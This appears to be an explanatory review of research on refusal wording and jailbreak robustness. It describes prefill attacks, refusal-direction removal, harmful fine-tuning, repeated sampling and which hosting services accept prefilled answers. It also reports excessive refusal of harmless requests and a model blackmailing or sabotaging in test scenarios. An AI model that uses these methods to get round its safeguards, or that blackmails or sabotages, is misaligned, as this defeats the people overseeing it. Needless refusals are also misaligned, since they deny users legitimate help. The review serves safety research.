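# Whether terse or reasoned refusals make a language model's safety more robust

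## What counts as a terse, a reasoned or a silent refusal, and how is robustness measured?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. The refusal can be a single sentence or include an explanation. Some systems reason out of the user's sight before they refuse, and some cut the answer off. People find ways around all of these. Which form is hardest to get around matters to developers because they write or generate the examples from which a model learns to refuse.

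Given a request $x$ and the tokens (words or fragments of words) already written, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write this as $P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_t$ is the next token and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. Software draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The draw is usually random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. Each token also depends on all the text before it, including any text the model didn't write.

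Refusal training shifts these probabilities. In the simplest version, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the model's parameters to make each refusal's tokens more probable after its request. According to Struppek and colleagues, the trained model often assigns high probability to refusal tokens immediately after a harmful prompt. The training makes a harmful answer less likely but doesn't remove the model's ability to write one. A jailbreak is any technique that gets the model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

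### One request, four refusals

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a fake doctor's note, to get out of work on Friday.

| Form | What the model writes out of sight | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| Terse refusal | Nothing | "I can't help with that." |
| Reasoned refusal | Nothing | "I can't help with that. The note would put a doctor's name to an examination that never took place, and your employer would rely on it." |
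| Private reasoning, then a terse refusal | "The user wants a medical note about a visit that did not happen. That is forgery, and it deceives the employer. Decline briefly." | "I can't help with that." |
| Silent block | Possibly a full answer, which a separate filter stops | A blank, or the same notice for every blocked request |

A terse refusal looks the same to users and attackers whether or not the model reasoned privately first. A silent block usually comes from a guardrail, a separate system that checks a model's outputs or actions. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) calls a guardrail silent if it returns nothing or a fixed message, and explanatory if it gives feedback about the particular rejection.

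*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits a refusal into a statement, which declines, and a rationale, which gives the reason. It also tests a rationale with no statement. In the doctor's note example, that would be only the last sentence of the reasoned refusal. The user still wouldn't get the note, but the reply would contain no explicit refusal.

Most refusals from current models include a reason. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. About 70% cited harm, ethics or law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. Refusals that cite the rules are a borderline case, because "my guidelines don't allow this" is an explanation but gives the user almost no information about the request. In another 2% of all cases, a provider's safety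 filter returned an error, which Li and colleagues describe as in some ways a "maximally bare refusal".

Three models in that sample, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, mostly refused without giving a reason. They are among the oldest in the sample, and Li and colleagues suspect that their safety training was cruder. Comparing existing terse models with ones that explain their refusals would therefore also compare older safety training with newer. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on different refusals.

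Some responses fit neither label. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) lists redirection and partial compliance alongside direct and explained refusals. Partial compliance means giving general information that nobody could act on, without stating a refusal. Of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected, 39% supplied a safer alternative. When a refusal includes both a reason and an alternative, comparing it with a terse refusal measures their combined effect.

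### Where the reason sits

A reason for refusing can appear in the training examples, in the model's private reasoning, or in the message the user reads. In the training examples, it changes the model's parameters and so its behaviour on every later request. In the private reasoning, it doesn't change the parameters, but it precedes the answer and can influence the current decision. In the visible message, it usually comes after the decision, so it affects what happens next. The user may give up or rephrase, an attacker may use the reason to plan another attempt, and the model processes it again as part of the conversation on the next turn.

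A result about one of these places need not hold for the others. Kim and Kim fine-tuned small models on refusals with and without statements and rationales, then began every test prompt with a generic cue to think step by step. Even with the cue, how often the models refused harmless requests still depended on what their training examples contained. This is a weak test of private reasoning, because nobody had trained these models to reason about safety. Deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, is a much stronger intervention.

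A model's private reasoning does not reliably appear in its refusal message. When Li and colleagues compared four models with reasoning mode on and off, the stylistic features of the refusals changed by only 2 percentage points on average. Qwen3-32B changed more, with bare refusals falling from 18% to 9%. Man and colleagues deliberately separate the reasoning from the message. They instruct their guardrail to decide before it writes a public message, and the attacker never sees its private rationale, however detailed.

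### Four properties that change together

Suppose a developer replaces "I can't help with that" throughout a training set with explained refusals. At least four properties change at once.

Adding a reason makes a refusal longer. In Kim and Kim's data, refusals that consisted of a statement averaged 89 characters, and those with a statement and a rationale averaged 457. The refusing sentence can also move, since it may now come at the beginning, middle or end of the answer. The wording becomes more varied, because terse refusals repeat a few stock phrases hundreds of times, while explanations differ from request to request. The reasons also differ in content, as some name the requested act and others are so general that they would fit any request.

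Kim and Kim varied these properties separately and found that they changed how often Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The model answered 39% of them after training on refusals that opened with the refusing sentence, 60% when that sentence came at the end, and 55% when it stayed at the start but was written in 15 different ways. When the training refusals had no refusing sentence, the model answered 66% after training on generic rationales and 80% after training on rationales that named the requested act. Length seems to explain little of the difference, since training on rationales cut to their first sentence (98 characters on average) still worked substantially better than training on bare statements of nearly the same length.

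Those figures concern harmless questions, not attacks, but variety appears to matter for attacks too. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found evidence in a one-billion-parameter model that more diverse refusal openings make refusals harder to remove from the model's internals. Researchers who compare varied explanations with one repeated sentence could easily mistake an effect of the variety for an effect of the reasons.

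### Ways of attacking a refusal

Many jailbreaks change the request by rephrasing it, translating it or putting it inside a story. Other attacks target the answer, the surrounding conversation or the model itself.

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer for it, so that the model continues from them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can do this. The prefilled text can be a short phrase, but *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens.

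A trajectory attack places a model partway through a series of harmful actions or leads it into such a series. It is a particular concern for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a payment system.

A multi-turn attack spreads over several messages, and the attacker often adjusts each message to the last reply.

Attackers with access to the model's parameters can also find and remove a refusal direction, which is a direction in the model's internal activations that strongly controls whether it refuses. Labunets notes that this suppresses refusals while largely preserving the model's other capabilities.

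### Attack success rate and false refusal

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. The name is a little misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, because the rate counts goals and not individual attacks. With $n$ requests $q_i$, up to $K$ responses $y_{it}$ to each, and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for compliance, a common definition is

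$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\right].$$

One success in a hundred tries counts as much as a hundred successes.

The choice of judge can determine whether an attack appears to succeed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model graded whether the response was specific and convincing. Many of the responses counted as successes did not answer the request. Of the 50 final responses that the researchers reviewed from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

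Keyword matching can bias a comparison of refusal styles. A model that refuses only by giving its reasons does not write "I'm sorry, but I can't", so a keyword judge would record its refusals as successful attacks. Kim and Kim instead used a language model as judge, which was right on 98% of the 120 examples they checked. But a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still bias the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each fail on half of all requests and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge reports failure rates of 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because it tends to miss harmful answers from the first and flag harmless answers from the second. Terse and explained refusals differ enough as text that a judge could make similarly uneven errors on them.

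A false refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" Studies have to report false refusals alongside attack success, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Man and colleagues score their guardrail separately on benign tasks because otherwise "rejecting everything would appear optimal".

Less extreme cases also require both the attack success rate and the share of harmless requests answered. Kim and Kim trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B on statements with rationales and another on rationales alone. Both versions complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. On a second harmful set, the rationale-only model complied with 6% and the other with 2%. The gap was much larger on XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where the rationale-only model answered 71% and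 the other 39%.

### Repeated tries

Because a language model samples its tokens at random, an attacker who meets a refusal can ask again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1 - (1-p)^K$. With $p = 5\%$ and 20 tries, this is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A defence that halves $p$ to 2.5% lowers the chance to about 40%, but an attacker who makes 40 tries raises it back to about 64%.

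An attack success rate means little without the number of tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The first method could choose from 392 responses per request, while the second got only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time.

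Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get past a model's refusals. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2-7B on 50 harmful requests in their original wording. None succeeded in the main benchmark, but when the researchers sampled 100 responses to each request, their language-model judge found at least one success for half of the requests.

Applying the formula to an average success rate can overstate how many requests an attacker breaks when some requests are harder than others. Suppose half the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average per try is still 5%, but after 20 tries at each request the attacker has broken about 44% of them, compared with the 64% the formula gives.

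The bigger assumption is that attempts are independent. An attacker who adapts each attempt to earlier responses can succeed more often than one who ignores them, given the same number of tries. Man and colleagues report that, with no guardrail in place, fixed attacks on two leading agents succeeded in 0.1 to 0.2% of cases, while adaptive attacks succeeded in 66 to 74%. Adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap, because the adaptive attacker could also rewrite the user's messages and had five attempts instead of one.

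Within a single conversation, an earlier refusal by itself changes an attacker's chance of success, sometimes lowering it. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) made a large request designed to draw a refusal, then a smaller version of it. The requests were for contentious opinions about institutions, not dangerous content. Claude Opus 5 granted the smaller request 66% of the time after the large one, up from 29% with no history, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 25% to 2%. Twenty turns of one conversation are therefore not twenty independent attempts, so researchers have to measure the success rate across them directly.

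## If only the wording of the training refusals changes, which wording resists jailbreaks better?

In the most direct comparison available, models trained on refusals that contained a reason resisted jailbreaks somewhat better than models trained on bare statements. Kim and Kim trained copies of the same models on the same harmful requests and changed only the text of the refusals. The advantage was clear in two of their four models, small in a third and absent in the fourth. Including a sentence like "I can't help with that" in the refusals barely affected resistance to jailbreaks, but it greatly changed how many harmless requests the models turned away.

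### How the experiment worked

Kim and Kim started from four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Base models have learned to predict text but have not been separately trained to follow instructions or refuse, which keeps a company's earlier safety training out of the comparison. They trained each one on 1,024 ordinary requests with answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals.

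A larger model first rewrote every refusal as one refusing sentence followed by at least two sentences of explanation. It then cut these down, keeping the original words where it could, to make three training sets: one with only the refusing sentences, one with only the explanations, and one with both. The requests, ordinary examples and training settings were the same for all three.

One of the terse refusals, "I cannot provide assistance with inappropriate or illegal activities", hints at a reason, so the terse and reasoned refusals aren't perfectly distinct. If anything, this overlap should make the measured effect of explanations smaller.

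### Results on jailbreaks

Kim and Kim tested the models on four public benchmarks. HarmBench is a standard collection of harmful tasks, and JailbreakBench is a standard set of requests for comparing jailbreaks. WildJailbreak includes prompts built from tricks people have used on real chatbots. SORRY-Bench covers many categories of unsafe request in varied phrasings. The table gives the percentage of requests each model complied with, so lower is better.

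| Model | Training refusals | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak | SORRY-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement only | 31 | 13 | 24 | 30 | 25 |
| | Rationale only | 25 | 8 | 17 | 29 | 20 |
| | Both | 25 | 11 | 19 | 27 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | Statement only | 32 | 14 | 33 | 30 | 27 |
| | Rationale only | 20 | 5 | 16 | 19 | 15 |
| | Both | 21 | 6 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
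| Gemma-2-9B | Statement only | 25 | 2 | 14 | 21 | 16 |
| | Rationale only | 19 | 4 | 10 | 19 | 13 |
| | Both | 18 | 4 | 14 | 19 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Statement only | 19 | 4 | 16 | 19 | 15 |
| | Rationale only | 19 | 5 | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| | Both | 19 | 5 | 19 | 20 | 16 |

Rationales alone did better than statements alone in 12 of the 16 comparisons, tied in two, and did worse in two by a point or two. The largest gap was for Mistral on WildJailbreak, where compliance was 33% after training on statements and 16% after training on rationales. Averaged over all four models, compliance was about 20% after training on statements alone and 16% after training on rationales, with or without a statement. Removing the statement from refusals that included a rationale made little difference, never changing compliance by more than 4 points.

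Kim and Kim give a single figure for each model and condition, without error bars, so it's hard to tell whether a gap of a few points is real. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with three random seeds, in which harmful-response rates typically had a spread of about 2 points, and sometimes nearly 4. Compared with that spread, Mistral's 12-point average gap is very likely real and Llama's 5-point gap probably is. The 1-point gaps between the two versions with a rationale are too small to be informative.

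Length is a bigger problem, because the refusals with a rationale were also much longer. Kim and Kim used one-sentence rationales to control for length, but tested them only on direct and harmless requests, not on jailbreaks. The jailbreak advantage could therefore come from training on longer refusals, regardless of their content.

These benchmarks also test only single requests with adversarial or varied wording. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include prefilling, multi-turn attacks or an attacker who adapts to earlier replies. The models always chose the most probable next token, so an attacker could not get a different answer by repeating a request.

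Retries could matter for this comparison in particular. Kim and Kim measured how spread out each model's choice of first token was, using its entropy,

$$H_1 = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the answer starts with token $v$. On the harmful requests in AdvBench, Llama's average entropy was 0.04 after training on both parts and 1.11 after training on rationales alone. With natural logarithms, 1.11 is about as uncertain as an even choice among three tokens, while 0.04 is close to certainty. A model that nearly always opens with the same apology gives an attacker little to gain from repeated sampling at that first step. The rationale-only model has several likely openings. They may all lead to safe explanations, but Kim and Kim did not check what happens when someone samples a hundred answers.

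### Direct harmful requests

Models trained on rationales alone complied slightly more often with plainly harmful, undisguised requests. The difference appeared mainly on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 such requests, where Llama complied with 6% after rationales alone and 2% otherwise. Mistral complied with 6% after rationales alone, 1% after statements and 0% after both. Gemma and Qwen each complied with 3% after rationales alone and between 0% and 3% otherwise.

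Much of this disadvantage may come from the judge. Kim and Kim had a second model, GPT-5.1, grade the responses under the same protocol, and the rationale-only figures fell from 6% to 2% for Llama and from 6% to 0% for Mistral. Under the criteria, a response counts as compliance if it addresses the request even indirectly. An explanation with no refusing sentence can be borderline under that rule, so two judges may well grade it differently. GPT-5.1 did not regrade the jailbreak results, which could contain the same kind of error.

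Compliance also didn't rise steadily with more safety training. With 512 safety examples instead of 256, the rationale-only models' compliance on MaliciousInstruct reached 12% for Mistral and 11% for Gemma. With 2,048 examples, it was 4% for both.

### Harmless requests

The refusing sentence mattered far more for false refusals. The table shows the percentage of XSTest-Safe prompts that each model answered after training on each variant, so higher is better here.

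| Training refusals | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48 | 56 | 50 | 31 |
| Statement, then rationale | 39 | 49 | 44 | 37 |
| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 58 | 57 | 56 | 61 |
| Rationale, then statement | 60 | 60 | 54 | 61 |
| One of 15 varied statements, then rationale | 55 | 63 | 44 | 43 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44 | 55 | 51 | 54 |
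| Rationale only | 71 | 75 | 68 | 65 |
| First sentence of the rationale only | 74 | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| Generic rationale | 66 | 69 | 60 | 60 |
| Request-specific rationale | 80 | 83 | 72 | 72 |

Training on rationales alone improved jailbreak resistance by 18 to 34 points over training on statements alone. Adding a refusing sentence before the same rationales removed most or all of that gain, and three of the four models then answered fewer harmless questions than after training on statements alone. One-sentence rationales worked about as well as full ones in all four models.

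The scoring probably exaggerates the gap, though. On harmless questions, the judge counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any refusal or disclaimer, even when the requested information follows. In Kim and Kim's example, a model asked how to shoot a goal in football apologised for having no physical abilities and then offered shooting tips, which counts as a refusal. On harmful requests, however, an apology followed by the information counts as compliance. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they penalise a model that apologises and then helps. Human raters agreed well with the judge on 550 answers, but all came from a rationale-only model, which had never learned to open with an apology.

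Even so, the other rows of the table help separate several explanations for the false refusals. Moving the refusing sentence from the start to the end recovered 10 to 24 points with nearly the same words. Opening with the refusal therefore seems to cause the false refusals, perhaps because a model that writes "I'm sorry" first is already committed to refusing before it says anything about the request.

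Even an opening that doesn't express a refusal can increase false refusals, which rose in all four models when every rationale began with "Thank you for asking!" The phrase accounted for between 39% (Qwen) and 84% (Llama) of the drop that a refusing sentence caused. Asked about the best way to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with this opening thanked the user, warned that working with pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber. The rationale-only model suggested epoxy putty. Presumably the phrase had become a signal that an explanation of some danger comes next.

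Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in a Llama model, which learned a fixed refusal about as fast as a fixed sentence about something unrelated. Within roughly 100 training steps, it reproduced either one almost perfectly, including in response to harmful requests it had not trained on. Apparently, a model can learn to give the same response to many different requests without learning much about any of them.

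Varying the refusing sentence helped less consistently. When 15 wordings replaced the original statements, Llama and Mistral answered 14 to 16 percentage points more of the harmless questions, Qwen 6 points more, and Gemma no more. But Mistral's compliance with direct harmful requests rose from 1% to 10% on AdvBench and from 0% to 9% on MaliciousInstruct, and Gemma's rose to 6% and 5%. These increases complicate the case for variety, which Labunets linked to refusals that are harder to remove from a model's internals.

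Rationales that named the requested act did better than generic ones by 12 to 14 points. For a request about making counterfeit money, the specific rationale is that counterfeiting is illegal, and the generic one is only that "this kind of behavior" is. On MaliciousInstruct, however, naming the act increased compliance by 1 to 5 points under the original judge and by 1 or 2 points under GPT-5.1.

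### What the refusing sentence teaches

The clearest causal evidence comes from an experiment with five words that look risky: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. Kim and Kim started from the rationale-only training set, chose one of the words, and added a refusing sentence only to the roughly 51 refusals whose requests contained it. If refusing sentences tie refusal to surface words, the model should become more likely to refuse harmless questions containing that word.

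For each of the five words, all four models answered fewer harmless questions when the refusing sentence had accompanied that word in training than after training on rationales alone. Llama's rate for "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%, and Mistral's rate for "steal" fell from 68% to 40%. Each figure is based on 50 questions, so a single answer changes it by 2 points, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall in all 20 cases.

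However, the effect was less specific than Kim and Kim suggest, because some of the damage spread beyond the word paired with the refusing sentence. Llama's rate on "money" questions fell from 60% to 42% when the sentence was paired with one of the other words, and to 36% when it was paired with "money". In Gemma, the average over all five words fell by 7 to 13 points whichever word they chose.

Kim and Kim also tested which words in a request influenced the models by blanking out one word at a time and measuring the change in first-token entropy. On 79 prompts from XSTest-Safe, they judged that the model trained on both parts depended mostly on risky-looking words in 61% of cases and on uninformative words in another 30%. For the rationale-only model, they judged the influential words to be meaningful in 99% of cases. These labels depend on human judgement, so the keyword experiment is stronger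 evidence.

Refusal training can teach a model to associate harmless wording with refusal, even when the wording of the refusals stays the same. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from a training set and had GPT-4o remove only the harm. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. Before refusal training, a Llama 3 model whose refusals had already been removed refused 4% of these harmless versions. After training on the harmful originals alongside ordinary answers, it refused 71%, or 45% when the harmless versions were loose paraphrases.

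To fix this, Xue and colleagues added such harmless versions, with helpful answers, to the training data and left the refusals unchanged. The model had refused 96% of the school mathematics problems in a standard set after ordinary training, but it refused only 1% after training on the new data. Attack success on SORRY-Bench rose from 1% to 8%. All of these results were measured by keyword matching, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but a developer can evidently reduce false refusals a great deal without changing the wording of the refusals.

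In Kim and Kim's results, models trained on both the refusing statement and the rationale resisted jailbreaks about as well as models trained on the rationale alone. But they made about as many false refusals as models trained on statements alone, and in the tests on Llama they depended heavily on surface words. These results don't fit well with the explanation that statement-only models are vulnerable because they rely on risky words, which a jailbreak can avoid. The refusing statement seems to cause the false refusals, while the rationale, or its length, seems to improve resistance to jailbreaks.

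### Larger models and more safety data

The pattern on harmless requests also holds in larger models. Llama-3.1-70B answered 75% of XSTest-Safe prompts after training on rationales, 38% after training on statements and 50% after training on both. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-72B were 79%, 53% and 42%. Kim and Kim didn't run the jailbreak benchmarks on these larger models, so their evidence about attacks is limited to models with at most 9 billion parameters.

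As the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the share of harmless questions in XSTest-Safe that Llama answered fell from 48% to 16% after training on statements, but stayed at about 70% after training on rationales. Adding hundreds more terse refusals such as "I can't help with that" may mostly teach the model to refuse harmless questions. Kim and Kim found the same ranking without any training when they put a few sample conversations in Llama's prompt. Llama answered 81% of XSTest-Safe when the samples contained only rationales, and 58% or 52% when they contained refusing sentences.

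These models still differ greatly from the ones that companies release. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of XSTest-Safe and complied with 7% of AdvBench, so Meta's training had already avoided most of the false refusals in Kim and Kim's experiment. It is unclear how much changing the refusal style would add to a full training process like Meta's.

### Do other experiments agree?

In the closest parallel, *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 15 base models, from 2 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 refusals. They compared standard refusals alone with standard refusals preceded by a rationale. With rationales written by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B answered 96% of XSTest-Safe, up from 64%. A smaller Llama model made fewer false refusals as the share of training refusals with a rationale rose in steps of 10%.

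This agrees with Kim and Kim, whose models also answered more harmless questions when a rationale preceded the refusing sentence than when the sentence stood alone. In the models for which Si and colleagues give detailed figures, rationales from GPT-4 raised or lowered compliance with harmful requests by at most 4 points. But Si and colleagues used only direct requests, so their experiment can't confirm the advantage against jailbreaks.

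Zhang and colleagues found that explanations did improve safety on direct requests. They trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests, and paired the harmful requests with fixed refusals, a chat model's usual responses, or explanations specific to each request. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench responses that their judge scored as harmful. The second figure in each cell is the rate after further training on 10,000 harmless examples, as when a customer adapts a model to a new task.

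| Model | Fixed refusals | Usual responses | Request-specific explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49, then 75 | 47, then 64 | 29, then 59 |
| Mistral-7B | 24, then 87 | 18, then 73 | 11, then 70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42, then 80 | 38, then 69 | 35, then 61 |

Explanations did best in every case, although most of the safety training wore off whatever the wording. The explanations were also much longer than fixed refusals, averaging 117 words in the Llama data, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one of their main diagnostics can't separate the effect of length from that of the link to the request. The advantage shrank when they counted only Llama responses with usable harmful detail. The rate of such responses was 24% after training on fixed refusals, 21% after training on explanations, and 28% with no safety training.

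The two experiments conflict on false refusals. Zhang and colleagues found similar rates on XSTest after training on fixed refusals and on explanations, while Kim and Kim found large differences. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues used nine ordinary training examples for each harmful request, while Kim and Kim used four. The scoring rules may also treat an apology followed by an answer differently.

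In *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025), removing the safety reasoning from the training data raised attack success across several types of jailbreak. Removing rephrased versions of the questions did too, so variety in the requests contributed separately. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B on structured reasoning reduced the success of several attacks, including prefilling. But it compares the trained model with the model before the extra training, not with a copy trained on terse refusals, so it can't isolate the effect of the reasons.

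The largest effect of adding reasons comes from a production model and a different kind of test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which the model didn't misbehave reduced this to 15%. Training on examples that also discussed the ethics of the choice, in text the user could read, reduced it to about 3%.

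Those situations involved no jailbreak attempts, and the better examples differed in more than their reasons, because Kutasov and colleagues had generated them with extra instructions meant to improve the responses. After training on a related dataset, in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas, the misbehaviour rate was about 1% if Claude had rewritten each response to fit Anthropic's written principles and 19% if it hadn't. The quality of the explanations may therefore matter as much as their presence. Kim and Kim's experiment used a few hundred refusals rewritten by a mid-sized open model, so it could understate the effect of good explanations.

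## Why does writing the start of a model's answer defeat its refusal?

Refusal training mainly changes how a model begins its answer, and prefilling lets an attacker write that beginning. In Kim and Kim's tests, the models always chose their own first words. If the attacker's opening is $k$ tokens long, written $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, the model draws its next token from

$$P(y_{k+1} \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}).$$

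The request $x$ is the same as before, but the model is now continuing an answer that has already started to comply.

The probability of a particular harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first $k$ tokens multiplied by the probability of the rest, given those tokens:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_{\le k} \mid x) \times P(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k}).$$

Training can make the overall compliance rate tiny by lowering only the chance that the model starts to comply. Suppose a model with no refusal training starts to comply with 80% of harmful requests and finishes 90% of the answers it starts. It then complies with 72% of requests. If training cuts the starting rate to 0.1% and leaves the finishing rate unchanged, the model complies with 0.09% of requests and looks very safe. Prefilling raises the starting rate to 100%, so the model complies with 90% of requests.

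### Safety training that only reaches the first few tokens

Real models are fairly close to this extreme case. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called the problem shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They tested Llama 2 and Gemma chat models on 330 harmful requests, and Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

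Researchers tested the effect of a refusal's opening words alone by making base models, which had no safety training, begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% for Llama and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. A base model's training text contains many refusals, so the model can continue one without further training. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect just by teaching the model to begin with a refusal.

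Qi and colleagues then compared each chat model with its base version, token by token, along the same harmful answers. They measured the difference between the two models' predictions with the KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<t}) \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<t})\big),$$

which is zero when the predictions are identical. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. A few words into a harmful answer, the chat model was predicting much the same text as a model with no safety training.

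Their explanation is that ordinary training rarely includes the situation a prefilling attack creates. Example answers written by people don't start with harmful instructions and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised for answers it generates itself, and once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, they hardly ever go on to include harmful text that could be penalised.

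When Qi and colleagues prefilled five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied 42% of the time. Ten tokens raised this to 52% and forty tokens to 57%, so most of the effect came from the first five.

An attacker doesn't always need to write the opening. Qi and colleagues got harmful answers to 55% of the requests by varying the sampling settings and drawing many answers, presumably because some draws happened not to start with a refusal. Further training can also remove the refusing opening. Six small updates on 100 harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. In a separate run, penalizing changes to the first five tokens kept the rate at 5%, compared with 89% without the penalty. This is good evidence that a large part of the model's safety depended on those tokens.

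### Who can prefill an answer

TrendAI's *Sockpuppeting*, a 2026 test by a security company, found that three common programs for hosting open-weight models accept prefilled answers by default.

Companies that run closed models can block prefilled answers. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, wrote that it disables prefilling for safety even though customers like the extra control. Developers also use prefilling for harmless purposes, such as making a model answer in a set data format. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended it as a "powerful technique". When Sanders urged Anthropic to disable it, someone on Anthropic's side replied that one reason for keeping it was that the company thought its separate safety classifiers were robust to prefilling.

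Anthropic once allowed prefilled answers, but according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request with one now returns an error, as it did with Fable 5.1. Under a narrow exception in Anthropic's *Messages* documentation, a developer can have a substitute model continue the partial answer after a refusal, using a one-time authorisation that expires after five minutes.

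Google's service accepted prefills for Gemini 2.5 Flash when TrendAI tested it, but blocked them for Claude Opus. Google may treat newer Gemini models differently. Whether a model accepts prefills can also depend on the provider. TrendAI could prefill GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure, but OpenAI's own service blocked prefills for it.

### How well prefilling works on recent open models

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test so far, with 50 open-weight models and 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They prepared five variants of each of 23 strategies for writing an opening, for a total of 115 openings per request. An attack counted as successful only if two separate judge models, which were not given the prefilled text, both rated the answer as strongly helpful for the harmful purpose.

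Let $S(r,a,v)$ be 1 if variant $v$ of strategy $a$ succeeds on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. With $R$ as the set of requests, the two measures of success are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_v S(r,a,v), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_{a,v} S(r,a,v).$$

The first measure describes an attacker who uses the single best strategy for a model on every request, with five tries per request, while the second describes one who can try all 115 openings on each request. If there are two requests, A and B, and one strategy works only on A and another only on B, the first measure is 50% and the second is 100%.

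The best single strategy succeeded 74% of the time against GLM-4.7 and over 90% of the time against Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. With every strategy allowed, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly all models. It was lower for the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, at about 32% with the best general strategy and 75% with all strategies together.

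Because a model might give a harmful answer in 115 tries even without prefilling, Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without it. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests that way, so prefilling accounts for only a small part of its result. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused much more consistently without prefilling, so their results are better evidence of the attack's effect.

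Larger models were generally no safer. The attack's success rates were similar across sizes within the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS families, and in one line of Qwen3 reasoning models the larger ones were easier to attack.

Across six recent models, opening the answer with a generic phrase of agreement succeeded on only 20% of requests on average, while agreement that named the requested act succeeded on 47%. Both openings skip the first position, where a refusal would normally begin, so skipping it can't explain the gap. Recent models can evidently often return to a refusal after a vague "yes", but they do so less often when the opening commits them to a specific harmful answer.

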